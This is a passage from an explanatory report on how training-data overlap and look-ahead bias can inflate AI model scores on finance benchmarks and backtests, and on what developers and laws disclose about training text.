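Nandula notes that models may have been trained on earlier filings, but that a memorised answer would still need a supporting quote. This requirement stops a model from scoring through recall alone, but a model could still search the page for a memorised figure and quote the line. When Nandula let models retry after a failed check, some found a real line containing a wrong figure, so some models can find a quote to fit an answer.

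For another 125 questions, the requested figure was missing from the pages, and Qwen3.5-9B correctly answered "not found" to 124 of them. A model that habitually answered from memory would have done worse, but the result again can't show how the model would answer if asked to use its memory.

The questions are now public, so the protection will not last for future models, but the tags make it fairly easy to write new ones after each round of filings. The tags would also allow a paired test that none of these studies has run. Researchers could use the same program to write questions about the same companies' filings from 2021 and from after a newer model was trained. An older model, released before both sets of filings, could show how much harder one set is than the other. If the newer model did better on the 2021 questions than on the later ones by more than this difference explains, the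 excess would be an estimate of inflation from source documents.

### Private questions in Finance Agent

Vals AI, a company that tests models, keeps its questions private instead. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu, 2025) describes the first version, which has 537 questions written by finance experts. The model works as an agent that can search the web and EDGAR, so it has to find the documents itself. The experts concentrated on documents from 2024 onwards, which most models of the time had not seen but newer models probably have.

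According to Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026), the benchmark's second version has 27 public questions, 450 that companies can license and 450 that remain private. Only the private questions count towards published scores. On November 19, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the leaderboard for version 2.1 with 69.47%.

Vals AI says it keeps the test set private because questions can leak into training directly or through synthetic data, but the source documents are still public. One sample question asks whether the health insurer Centene was closer to owing its customers a rebate in 2020 or in 2025. The answer requires the share of premiums spent on medical costs, which was 86.2% in 2020 and 91.9% in 2025. The 2020 report has been public for years, so a model may already have memorised the first figure. However, the second version of the test replaced many simple look-ups with questions that combine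 several documents, and one memorised figure is rarely enough to answer those.

Bigeard and colleagues say that tests without fresh questions often leave it unclear whether a model found an answer or remembered it. An agent with access to EDGAR can still answer without searching. In their tests, Llama 4 Maverick averaged only 1.7 tool calls per question and scored 3.1%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet searched much more and scored 44.3%. Llama 4 Maverick evidently could answer few questions from memory alone, but it was a weak model that often invented documents, so running the strongest models without search tools would be more informative.

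Training on the questions available for licence could also raise a model's score, because they come from the same distribution as the test. Vals AI divided its questions so that each part has the same mix of categories and difficulty. In the first version, models' scores on the two smaller parts and on the test set had a correlation of 0.98. Vals AI had not yet published any questions, so this shows that the parts were similar, not that the models were uncontaminated. The correlation can still serve as a baseline for later checks. A model that does much better on the licensed questions than its private score predicts has probably trained on them, although the training may have raised its private score too.

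To test a closed model, Vals AI has to send its private questions to the developer's servers and rely on the developer not to use them for training.

The table shows which kinds of overlap each approach excludes. The column for new filings applies to models that finished training before the filings appeared.

| Overlap with the test | Financial Touchstone before publication | *Show Your Work*, new filings | Finance Agent, private questions |
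|---|---|---|---|
| Exact questions with answers | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded if secrecy holds |
| Semantic duplicates | Possible | Excluded, except for earlier periods | Possible, but less likely for complex questions |
| Other items from the same distribution | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Source documents | Possible | Excluded | Possible |
| General text from the field | Possible | Possible | Possible |

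Using new filings protects best against the contamination that a domain corpus is most likely to cause, but keeping the questions private protects better against a developer who wants to copy the test. A test could do both, though a model could still have been trained on similar questions.

On the October 2026 leaderboard for Finance Agent's second version, Ling 3.0 Flash scored 30.31%, and Ling 3.0 Flash Fin, apparently adapted for finance, scored 54.93%. If the questions stayed private, memorising them cannot explain the 24.6-point gain. The finance model may have learned more about accounting, practised using search tools on similar tasks, or trained on the filings behind the questions. Testing both models on filings newer than either would show how much of the gain remains when neither could have trained on the source documents.

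## Financial forecasts tested on years the model has read about

Some finance tests require a forecast instead of a figure from a report. The usual method is a *backtest*, in which researchers choose a past date, give the model only information that was public by then, and compare its forecast with what happened next. But a language model may have learned the outcome from training text published after that date, so restricting the prompt is not enough. The resulting error is called *look-ahead bias*.

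Amazon's share price fell by 11.91% in the four weeks after April 1, 2022. Suppose a researcher gives a model the news up to that date and asks whether the price will rise or fall. If the model was trained on news from 2023, that news probably included articles looking back on a bad year for technology shares, and perhaps some about this fall. The model can then answer "fall" without analysing the prompt. The researcher would count this as a correct forecast, and a simulated trader who followed it would make a profit that the model could not have earned at the time.

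The articles are ordinary news rather than leaked test items, so they would remain even if a developer removed every benchmark file from the training text. Text that doesn't mention Amazon can also help, since a model trained on reports that technology shares did badly in 2022 can predict "fall" for dozens of companies. General text from the field can therefore inflate a forecasting score, although it would count as legitimate background in a test on an attached report. Measuring the inflation would require a training text *D′* that ends on April 1, 2022.

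### Memorised prices and statistics

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for economic figures and share prices, giving it little more than the name of the quantity and the date. They compared its answers for dates before and after October 2023, its reported *knowledge cutoff*, the date when its training text ends.

| Quantity | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
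|---|---|---|
| US unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| S&P 500 daily close, average error | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| S&P 500 daily close, right direction | 80.6% | 45.7% |
| S&P 500 with the last two closes supplied, average error | 0.50% | 0.64% |
| S&P 500 with the last two closes supplied, right direction | 80.8% | 54.4% |

When the prompt included the last two closing prices, GPT-4o came within 0.64% of the index's closing level on days it could not have read about, because the index rarely moves far in a day. With those prices in the prompt, memory had a visible effect only on how well the model predicted the direction of the move. Recall of individual share prices was more accurate for larger companies. For 2014 to 2023, the average error was 3.2% for the largest fifth of companies and 15.2% for the smallest fifth.

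For *Profit Mirage* (2025), Li, Zeng and colleagues wrote 2,000 questions about market history from January 2022 to June 2023, including the one about Amazon, and tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3 on them. Average accuracy was 85.37% for prices, 89.83% for the best and worst performers on a given day, 90.23% for trends and 92.94% for the effects of events.

An answer within 1% of the true price earned a full point, and one within 3% earned half a point. On trend questions, the correct direction alone earned half a point. The price results are the most convincing, because it is hard to guess a share price to within 3% from a date. Answers about events are easier to guess, because most people would expect bad news to lower a share price. Li and colleagues do not report comparable scores for dates after the cutoffs, which would have shown how much guessing contributed.

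### Trading before and after the cutoff

*Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) points out that recall questions may not show how look-ahead bias affects an investment decision. Li and colleagues also tested five published trading agents, all running on GPT-4o, on shares in the Nasdaq-100 index. The agents traded in the second and third quarters of 2021, before the model's cutoff, and in the third and fourth quarters of 2024, after it. The market rose by similar amounts in the two periods, 13.79% and 13.35%.

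The agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period. Their *Sharpe ratios*, which divide the average return above the risk-free interest rate by the variability of returns, were 51% to 62% lower. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents recognise patterns from their training data rather than forecast.

Look-ahead bias probably explains part of the fall, but two half-years of data are too little to show how much. For a strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio *S*, the *t*-statistic after *y* years is roughly *S* × √*y*, and researchers usually want a value of about 2 before they rule out luck. After half a year, even a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 2 would reach only 1.4. Individual shares may also have been harder to pick in one period than in the other, even though the whole market rose by a similar amount in both.

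The paper's introduction makes the stronger claim that almost every published agent fails to beat a random baseline after the cutoff. This is hard to accept given another of its experiments, in which three multi-agent systems earned more than simply holding the asset on all six assets tested from July 2024 to June 2025. TradingAgents, for instance, returned 59.28% on Nvidia, compared with 27.81% from holding the share. One year of results on six well-known assets can't establish skill either, but the agents' returns had not disappeared.

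Trading backtests can be inflated by survivorship bias, the error of testing only on companies that still exist, as well as by look-ahead bias. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites work on the FINSABER framework in which much of the excess return from language models disappeared after the researchers controlled for both biases.

A smaller experiment by Li and colleagues is more directly relevant to domain corpora. They fine-tuned two general models on a financial dataset covering the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index from January 2020 to December 2022, then tested them on the same companies in the first half of 2022. Accuracy rose from 51.6% to 72.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 54.7% to 76.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. On data outside the training set, accuracy fell by 21.5% and 18.1% of its starting value, respectively. A developer who saw only the first result would think the financial data had taught the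 models to forecast.

### Stated cutoffs and instructions to ignore the future

Researchers often try to avoid look-ahead bias by testing only on data from after the developer's stated training cutoff, by asking the model what it knows, or by telling it to answer as if the date were earlier. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested these safeguards with FinDendro, a benchmark of 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026. The facts are monthly economic figures, month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions.

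Each numerical question offers four values, spaced about one typical monthly change apart. In 47% of these questions, a model could succeed by choosing the value closest to last month's, so Qian and colleagues left them out when measuring knowledge. Because the central bank kept rates unchanged in 78% of months, they scored the rate questions by averaging the accuracy on rises, cuts and unchanged rates, so that always answering "unchanged" scores one third. After these controls, 1,340 facts remained, and guessing would score about 27%.

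A second version of each question listed every value twice, once with a statement that the model knew it and once with a statement that it was guessing. A third version asked for a prediction in the same way, and a fourth added an instruction such as "Assume that today is May 31, 2023" before a question about June.

| Model | Correct | Claimed to know | Correct among facts it claimed not to know | Claimed to know, without and with a past date | Correct, without and with a past date |
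|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 61% | 39%, 1% | 76%, 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 48% | 37%, 46% | 44%, 43% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 34% | 33%, 4% | 43%, 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 29% | 63%, 0% | 41%, 41% |

The first two columns are not strictly comparable because the claims cover all 2,226 facts, while the accuracy covers only the controlled ones. There is still a clear mismatch between GPT-5's claims and its accuracy. It chose the right value for 75% of the facts from before its measured cutoff that it claimed not to know, compared with 33% for later facts. When asked for Intel's closing price in January 2021, it selected both the statement that it did not know and the correct price, $55.51, which would pass for a forecast in a backtest.

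In Qian and colleagues' test, giving GPT-5 a past date changed its answers about its own knowledge but barely changed its accuracy. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found something similar when they told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked for US economic growth. When they put the instruction only in the system message, which sets general rules for a conversation, GPT-4o's answers were on the correct side of 2.5% for 98.0% of the later quarters. When they also put it in the question, the model declined to answer for 38 of 51 quarters and was right for 69% of the rest. Qian and colleagues' format did not allow refusals, so their result may not apply to every way of giving the instruction.

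But a drop in accuracy would not prove that the instruction had worked. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that a correct answer may come from skill or memory, and a wrong one from real ignorance or from the model imitating a forecaster of the time. Without further assumptions, researchers cannot tell from the output what a model trained only on earlier text would have predicted. To follow such an instruction, a model must also be able to order events reliably. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, models quickly got worse at ordering events they had learned about in training as the problems became harder.

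Stated cutoffs performed better in the FinDendro tests than the other two safeguards. Qian and colleagues dated the end of a model's knowledge to the last quarter in which its accuracy stayed above the midpoint between chance and its own level for 2015 to 2020. For GPT-5, this was the third quarter of 2024, which matches its stated cutoff of September 2024. Llama-3.3-70B fell to chance after mid-2021, ten quarters before its stated cutoff. For these facts, testing either model on periods after its stated cutoff would therefore have been safe. DeepSeek-V3.2 has no stated cutoff, so an evaluator would have to measure one.

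*FinCutBench* (2026) notes that a single cutoff date is still a simplification, because financial knowledge varies by company and type of fact. Further training can also make the date outdated. If a developer takes a general model with a stated cutoff of December 2023 and continues pretraining it on news up to mid-2025, a backtest on 2024 is no longer safe from contamination.

### A test for look-ahead bias

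In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) developed a test to get round the problem described by Lopez-Lira and colleagues. It adds the assumption that if memorisation improves a model's forecasts, they should be more accurate on the days the model has memorised best.

In one test, researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B a company's name and a date, with no news, and asked it to answer that the share price went up, that it went down, or that the model did not recall. They measured recall, from 0 to 1, by adding the probabilities the model gave to "up" and "down". In July 2020, the photography company Kodak announced a government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs, and its shares rose by about 318% the next day. For the day of the rise, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

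Separately, the model judged whether each of 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023 was good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the company's share price. Gao and colleagues then fitted

next-day return = φ × judgement + η × recall + δ × (judgement × recall) + company and date effects + error

A positive δ means that the judgements predict returns better when recall is high. With returns in percentage points, they found φ = 0.141 and δ = 0.162. A judgement one step more favourable was therefore associated with a return 0.141 points higher on days with no recall and 0.303 points higher on days with full recall. Without the recall terms, the average effect was 0.21 points.

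Gao and colleagues report that a one-standard-deviation increase in recall strengthened the judgement's effect by about 32% of its average size. They designed the test to detect bias rather than measure it, so this figure is not an estimate of inflation. But if memory explains the whole difference between days with and without recall, the average effect without it would have been 0.141 points, or about a third lower. When the model predicted companies' capital spending from transcripts of investor calls, the same increase in recall strengthened the effect by about 12%, which was only just statistically significant.

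Memory may not explain the whole difference. News coverage is heaviest when prices move sharply, so the days a model remembers best may also be the days when good and bad news have the largest effects. Average recall of share movements peaked in 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually volatile. Even a reader who didn't know what came next could have used that year's headlines to predict larger moves.

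Gao and colleagues repeated the test on 2024, after the model's cutoff, and δ was no longer significant. This check is weaker than it looks, because recall was below 0.0001 for every company and day, leaving almost no variation from which to estimate δ. Comparing volatile and quiet days in 2024 would be more useful, because memory could not explain any difference between them. The model's judgements still predicted returns in 2024, and the effect was larger than before, at 0.436 points, so its apparent skill with headlines was not all look-ahead bias.

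The recall measure is also a reason for caution about Llama-3.3-70B's early cutoff in FinDendro. The model still classified shares as rising or falling in 2022 and 2023, and stopped only in 2024. Some of these answers may have been false claims of knowledge, which Qian and colleagues also found up to early 2023. But a model may recall that a share fell without recalling its price, so it would be unwise to start a backtest in late 2021.

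The test needs no retraining and works on any model whose answer probabilities are available. It can show that a backtest is unreliable, but it does not produce a corrected score.

### Masking company names

Another approach is to hide the company's name, and sometimes products and dates, so the model can't connect the text with what happened later. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) lists finance studies that use masking, some in their main analysis and others as a check.

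Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, point out that masking removes both look-ahead bias and what they call the distraction effect, in which a model's general associations with a company interfere with its scoring of the news. Look-ahead bias should raise returns in a backtest, while distraction can lower them. According to Lopez-Lira and colleagues, the masked headlines gave better forecasts than the originals even within the training period, which suggests that distraction was the larger effect. Comparing masked and unmasked scores therefore does not isolate look-ahead bias and could miss it.

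Masking also often fails to hide the company. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, numbers, places and dates from the opening statements of calls with investors and asked GPT-4o to identify the source. It named the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, in 66% of calls by large companies and in 31% of those by small ones. It was usually much worse at dates, giving the right quarter and year for only about 8% of large companies' calls and 2% of Meta's, but for 93% of Apple's. A model that recognises Meta but not the quarter cannot simply recall the next quarter's result, although having read that Meta prospered over the decade may still help.

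Masking hides a company's identity better in short texts than in long ones. Given a single masked headline about a company in the largest tenth by size, GPT-4o named the right company 7.5% of the time, compared with 7.0% for always guessing the company with the most headlines. For smaller companies, it was right less than 4% of the time.

Masking removes information that a forecaster could legitimately have used. A forecaster in 2022, for example, would have known that a headline was about Amazon. One masking method, entity neutering, seems to lose little, since its developers found that the masked text predicted returns about as well as the original. But the more thoroughly a researcher masks a text, the less the test resembles the forecasting task.

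### Models trained up to a given date

The most direct solution is to train a model only on text published before the forecast date. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, on text up to the end of 1999. They then trained each model on one more year of text at a time, saving a version for every year up to 2024.

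To test them, the researchers converted each day's headlines about a company into an embedding and used a regression to predict the return on its shares the next trading day. They simulated buying the tenth of shares with the highest predicted returns and betting against the tenth with the lowest. For each year of the backtest, which ran from January 2008 to July 2023, they used the version trained on text up to the end of the previous year.

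| Model | Parameters | Training text ends | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8,030 million | December 2023 | 4.90 |
| ChronoBERT | 149 million | Year before the forecast | 4.80 |
| ChronoGPT | 124 million | Year before the forecast | 4.48 |
| BERT | 110 million | October 2018 | 4.18 |
| FinBERT | 110 million | December 2019 | 3.86 |
| StoriesLM | 110 million | December 1963 | 3.42 |

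ChronoBERT nearly matched Llama 3.1, which is more than 50 times larger and was trained on text from the whole period. The difference was not statistically significant, and He and colleagues conclude that look-ahead bias is modest in this task. FinBERT's domain corpus of company filings, analysts' reports and calls with investors could have given it advance information about most of the test period, yet it did worse than ChronoBERT, which had no such advantage. StoriesLM was trained on no text from after 1963 and still reached 3.42, so much of the result seems to require only a basic understanding of headlines.

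The conclusion may not extend to large models that give forecasts in words. Here the models only supplied embeddings, and a regression trained on past returns made the forecasts. Llama 3.1 and ChronoBERT also differ in design, so a weakness in Llama's embeddings could hide a benefit from hindsight.

Different versions of ChronoBERT make a cleaner comparison because they have the same size and design. When He and colleagues compared them, the results were similar for all versions, including those trained on text from after the test period. But models this small may retain too little of their training text to show how much recall can improve forecasts. When Qian and colleagues tested versions of ChronoGPT and two other families of date-limited models on FinDendro, accuracy was between 25% and 30% both before and after each cutoff, which is close to chance.

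In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained a larger series of four-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens of dated web text. They report that portfolios based on the models' embeddings performed close to those based on models without a date limit. They say that avoiding look-ahead bias reduces performance very little, but their language tests don't fully support this. The 2024 version averaged 58.1% on seven tests of reasoning and general knowledge, compared with 69.2% for Gemma-3-4B, an unrestricted model of similar size. The much smaller Gemma-3-1B scored 58.5%.

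These models are expensive to produce, since each forecast date needs its own version and little text is available from the early years. To train ChronoBERT, He and colleagues had only seven billion tokens from before 2000 and went through them more than 70 times. Investors also want to know how well a particular commercial model forecasts, which they cannot learn by backtesting a different, date-limited model.

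The evidence that look-ahead bias is small comes mostly from tests using headlines, next-day returns and embeddings, while the strongest evidence of memorisation comes from asking large models directly about prices and economic figures. No published study has trained two large models that differ only in whether their training text ends in 2021 or 2023, then compared their forecasts of 2022 share prices. Adding a finance corpus with the matching end date to each model's training text would show how much of a finance model's forecasting record comes from training on later news.

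## What developers disclose about training text, and what it lets others check

Most of the methods described so far substitute for information that the developer already has. Three models released between July and September 2026 show how differently developers treat that information.

### "High-quality financial data"

Ant Group developed Ling 3.0 Flash Fin, the finance model that beat its base model by 24.6 points on Finance Agent. Its model card, *Ling-3.0-flash-Fin*, describes the model as Ling-3.0-flash with continued training on "high-quality financial data". The card does not give the data's sources, dates or amount, and does not report any search for overlap with tests. The data could include annual reports, textbooks, exercises with worked answers or records of agents using search tools.

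Ant Group released a finance test, FinFIRST, alongside Ling. In its press release, Ant Group (2026) describes 123 expert-written tasks, developed with support from investment bankers at China International Capital Corporation and graded against 701 criteria. Financial experts also helped shape Ling's own tasks, data and evaluation. If similar ideas about good work shaped both the training tasks and the test, Ling could do well on FinFIRST without having seen any of its questions, because it would have practised the same kind of task. FinFIRST would then be a poor way to compare Ling with other companies' models.

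The independent tester Artificial Analysis gave the model 23 on its general Intelligence Index and 24 on its Finance and Accounting Index, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Ant Group's Free Finance AI Model Lands on the Efficiency Frontier* (2026). These scores help buyers compare the model with rivals, but they don't show what the financial training added. Finance Agent scores are more informative because Vals AI also tested the base model. But Ant Group lists Finance Agent among its own evaluations of the model, so the developers knew the format and could have trained the model on similar tasks.

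None of this is evidence of contamination, because the description fits a corpus that contains every filing used in Finance Agent as well as one that overlaps with no test.

Because the finance model's weights are public, outsiders who can also run the base model could compare how well the two predict a set of filings. If continued training included only some of the filings, the finance model's loss should have fallen more on those than on the rest. Comparing the two models removes much of the effect of standard wording, which both predict easily. But the method would miss filings that the base model had already learned well, and it would not show whether exposure to filings had inflated test scores.

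### A company's code in its own test

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, disclosed one specific overlap. It trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, so the test's owner had also helped to train the model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI launched the model in July 2026 after acquiring Cursor.

Cursor disclosed in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that the model's training data accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase. This gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, Cursor's own programming test. Cursor wrote that "the exact impact is unclear" and left the score out of the announcement. It also removed the data for future models and began a larger update of the test.

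The footnote implies that at least some CursorBench tasks draw on Cursor's code, which would make the snapshot source material for those tasks. Outsiders could hardly have found this overlap, since they had neither the training text nor the company's internal code. Readers could learn from the disclosure which score to distrust, but not how old the snapshot was or how many tasks it affected. Cursor could have estimated the effect by comparing the model's scores on tasks about code in the snapshot with its scores on tasks about newer code, using a model trained without the snapshot to adjust for difficulty.

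Readers could still come across the score elsewhere. A separate product page, Cursor's *Grok 4.5*, had a chart of results that included CursorBench.

Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports that Grok 4.7 scored 46.3% on CursorBench 4.0, a newer version of the test, compared with 51.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 41.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores show no obvious advantage for Grok 4.7 on Cursor's own test, but they don't prove that Cursor removed all the relevant data, because a model with an inflated score can still lose to a stronger one.

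### Rephrased test questions in public data

Soofi S is a model from a German research consortium. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) give the approximate number of tokens from every source in the model's training text, about 27 trillion tokens in total. One source, QA-base, made up about 0.05% of the text used in a late stage of pretraining. The consortium disclosed that it meant QA-base to contain rephrased questions from the training sets of 25 common benchmarks, which come from the same distribution as the test questions.

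Shortly after the model's release in July 2026, people who examined the published dataset found that it also contained rephrased test questions from GPQA, the graduate-level science benchmark, in English and German. GPQA has no training set, but Hugging Face, the site that hosts it, labels its single file of questions "train" by default, and the program that built QA-base selected data by that label. The same mistake let in three other benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, but the consortium had not reported scores on those.

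During the late stage of training, the model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, rose from 32.3% to 43.4%. The developers were watching the scores, but the 11.1-point gain did not stand out because the model also gained 18.3 points on HumanEval and 9.0 on the science and mathematics part of MMLU. Droste and colleagues conclude that such slow inflation looks the same as real improvement on a graph of scores.

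How much of the gain was inflation is unknown. The Decoder's original report, *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), put Soofi S 9.6 points ahead of Nemotron 3 Nano on GPQA-Diamond, a difference of only 19 questions. The two models have the same architecture, but their training texts differ in many ways besides the GPQA items. Repeating the late training stage without those items would measure the inflation properly. The published data make this possible in principle, although the stage covered 6.6 trillion tokens.

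The consortium withdrew its GPQA results, recalculated the averages for all the models in its comparison and published a corrected dataset. It now consults each benchmark's original publication to check which part it is using, and screens its training text for n-grams from its tests. The first check addresses the cause, but the n-gram screen might not have caught these questions, because such filters miss most semantic duplicates.

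Members of the consortium told The Decoder that the discovery was possible only because the data were public. That seems right, since the mistake had not been apparent from the scores, and a similar one in a secret corpus could easily have gone unnoticed. Ellamind also tested the model on questions it had kept private and confirmed the overall results, but the company belongs to the consortium and so is not independent.

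One source remains closed, an archive called Genios that the consortium licensed. It holds 193 million articles from 916 German newspapers and trade publications, dated 2010 to 2025, and made up 1.3% of the text for the main stage of pretraining. Droste and colleagues can publish only summary statistics about it, but they estimate that others could reconstruct about 99% of the mixture. The missing part hardly matters for a science test, but it is the part most likely to contain the answers for a test on German companies or a backtest on German shares.

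### What each level of disclosure can rule out

A developer who discloses only a category label, such as "financial data", confirms that the model trained on text from the field but gives others no way to rule out overlap with any test.

A source list with dates is more useful. For example, a reader can infer from the description of BloombergGPT's archive that the model had probably seen many older annual reports from EDGAR, but none published in 2023. The dates must cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning. A source's absence from the list is weaker evidence, because a web crawl can contain copies of almost anything and news articles repeat figures from filings.

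Lists can also be incomplete. In a copyright suit, Meta identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material. The judge said the idea that Meta had used only nine seemed "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

Developers can search the corpus themselves and publish overlap statistics for each benchmark, as Wang, Liu and colleagues did for HRM-Text. To interpret these statistics, readers need the search method, the threshold for a match, the share of items affected and the score on the rest. If the developer also identifies the leaked items, anyone with the model's answers can calculate a floor score.

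The usual statistics don't include how many test questions have their source documents in the training text, which is what matters most for a domain corpus. Suppose a finance test has 1,000 questions, and the developer reports that the corpus contained the filings behind 900 of them. The model scores 78% on those and 73% on the other 100, or 77.5% overall. If the two groups are equally hard, the overall score is inflated by an estimated 4.5 points. But because the second group has only 100 questions, chance could move this estimate by about eight points in either direction. The disclosure would show that exposure was widespread, but not precisely how much it raised the score.

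A searchable corpus lets outsiders look for tests that the developer never considered, including tests written after the model was trained. The developer could run the search service itself and return only the number of matches or short excerpts. A researcher could then look up a company's revenue in several forms, such as "4.2 billion" and "4,200 million". Finding semantic duplicates would also require search by meaning and longer excerpts.

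Full release of the training text allows all these searches and also lets researchers train a comparison model without the overlapping text, if they can afford it. Even with full release, a search may cover only a small part of the corpus, as Spiesberger and colleagues' search of Olmo 3's pretraining text did.

The table shows what each level can rule out, assuming that the disclosure is accurate and covers all training.

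| Disclosure | Exact questions | Semantic duplicates | Other items from the same distribution | Source documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category label | No | No | No | No |
| Source list with dates | Only for questions written after the last date | Only for questions about later facts | No | Only for documents published after the last date |
| Overlap statistics for each benchmark | Yes, for the tests covered | Only if the developer searched by meaning | Only if the developer looked for them | Only if the developer looked for them |
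| Searchable corpus | Yes | Partly, if it allows searches by meaning | Partly | Yes, if users can identify the documents |
| Full release | Yes | Largely, at high cost | Largely, at high cost | Yes |

The table omits general text from the field because every domain corpus contains it and there is no reason to rule it out.

### How many developers report overlap

In 2024, *Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap* reviewed 30 models and found that the public could learn about overlap for only nine. Developers had published overlap statistics and methods for five of these models and released the training data for the other four. The paper proposed that developers do one or the other whenever they report results on a public test.

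The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a regular assessment by university researchers, adopted disclosure of the overlap between training text and tests as one of its 100 criteria in its latest edition. That edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assessed the main models of 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Twelve of the companies published evaluations of their models' abilities, and two also published the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed this overlap.

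The companies satisfied an average of 15% of the criteria on the properties of training data, such as its size and the subjects it covers, and eight satisfied none. IBM satisfied all of these criteria and scored 95 out of 100 overall, but it too failed the criterion on overlap. A company can therefore be open about its data and still leave readers to work out whether its test scores are inflated.

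The fall in the average overall score from 58 to about 41 does not show that practice has worsened since 2024, because 55 of the 100 criteria were new and others had become stricter. The index covers only companies, so it leaves out universities and non-profit developers, which produce many of the open-data models. It assesses models from the first half of 2025.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (August 2026) analysed 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Developers who call their models open now commonly publish the weights, but they seldom provide enough information for others to check whether the training text overlaps with a test.

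### What the law requires

Two laws now require developers to publish summaries of their training data. California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to generative AI systems available to the public in the state. It requires a high-level summary under twelve headings. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, by CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, lists the main ones, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the volume of data, the collection period, any processing and the use of synthetic data.

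The collection period could help researchers choose safe years for a backtest, but the other headings would reveal overlap only by chance. A summary for Ling 3.0 Flash Fin might name EDGAR. That would suggest a likely overlap with Finance Agent's source documents, but it wouldn't show which filings the model was trained on. A summary for Soofi S might mention rephrased benchmark questions without disclosing that some came from GPQA's test. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works.

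Early summaries have been vague. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's summary, which refers to publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. These broad categories would fit the training text of almost any large model.

The law may not survive in its present form. Musk's company xAI, which developed earlier Grok models, sued in December 2025, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets, compels speech and is too vague. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that on March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend enforcement, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. In response to the appeal, California argued that the law covers only commercial speech and gives consumers facts they need to choose between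 models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The appeals court heard the case on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission has had the power to enforce this duty since August 2, 2026. In its template for the summary, published in July 2025, the Commission asks developers to name large public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most scraped text, generally the top 10%. The summary for a model trained on many SEC filings from the web might therefore list the SEC's website. As in California, the reader would learn that the model had probably seen such filings, but not which ones.

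Text added to an existing model may also go undisclosed. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that adapts someone else's model generally takes on these duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Continued pretraining on a finance corpus will often use much less. The original developer's summary would not mention that corpus, and the company that added it might not have to publish a summary. California's law covers systems that a company has substantially changed by retraining or fine-tuning, so it applies to more finance models. Neither law would have required Bloomberg to disclose anything about BloombergGPT, which it never released to the public.

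Neither law requires developers to compare training text with tests. Legislators were mainly concerned with copyright, privacy and bias, and a list of sources is a reasonable start for those purposes. Orr argues that such lists are not enough even for those purposes, because they leave out why and how developers chose the data. For contamination, the contents of the data matter more than the reasons for choosing it, but the Soofi case partly supports Orr's argument, since the fault lay in how a program selected the data.

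### The case against disclosure

Developers have serious reasons to keep their training text secret. Choosing, cleaning and mixing it takes money and skill, and a detailed list would help competitors copy the result. For a finance model, the corpus may be the main thing that sets it apart. BloombergGPT's architecture was largely standard, but no competitor had Bloomberg's archive. CAIDP objects that xAI is claiming trade secrets in material it obtained from others. This objection is weak, because a selection of public material can be valuable even if each document is free to read.

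Licences can also prevent developers from releasing training text. The Soofi consortium wanted to publish everything but could not publish the Genios articles. Professional fields depend heavily on licensed material such as market data, legal databases and medical journals, so full release will often be harder for a domain corpus than for a general one.

Copyright suits also make disclosure financially risky. Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion, and a published list of books or newspapers could serve as evidence in another. Wan and colleagues accept that such cases discourage disclosure, but point out that companies facing similar conditions disclose very different amounts. IBM satisfied every criterion on the resources used to build its model, while Mistral and Midjourney satisfied none. Some companies may face greater legal risks than others, but these differences in disclosure suggest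 that secrecy is partly a choice.

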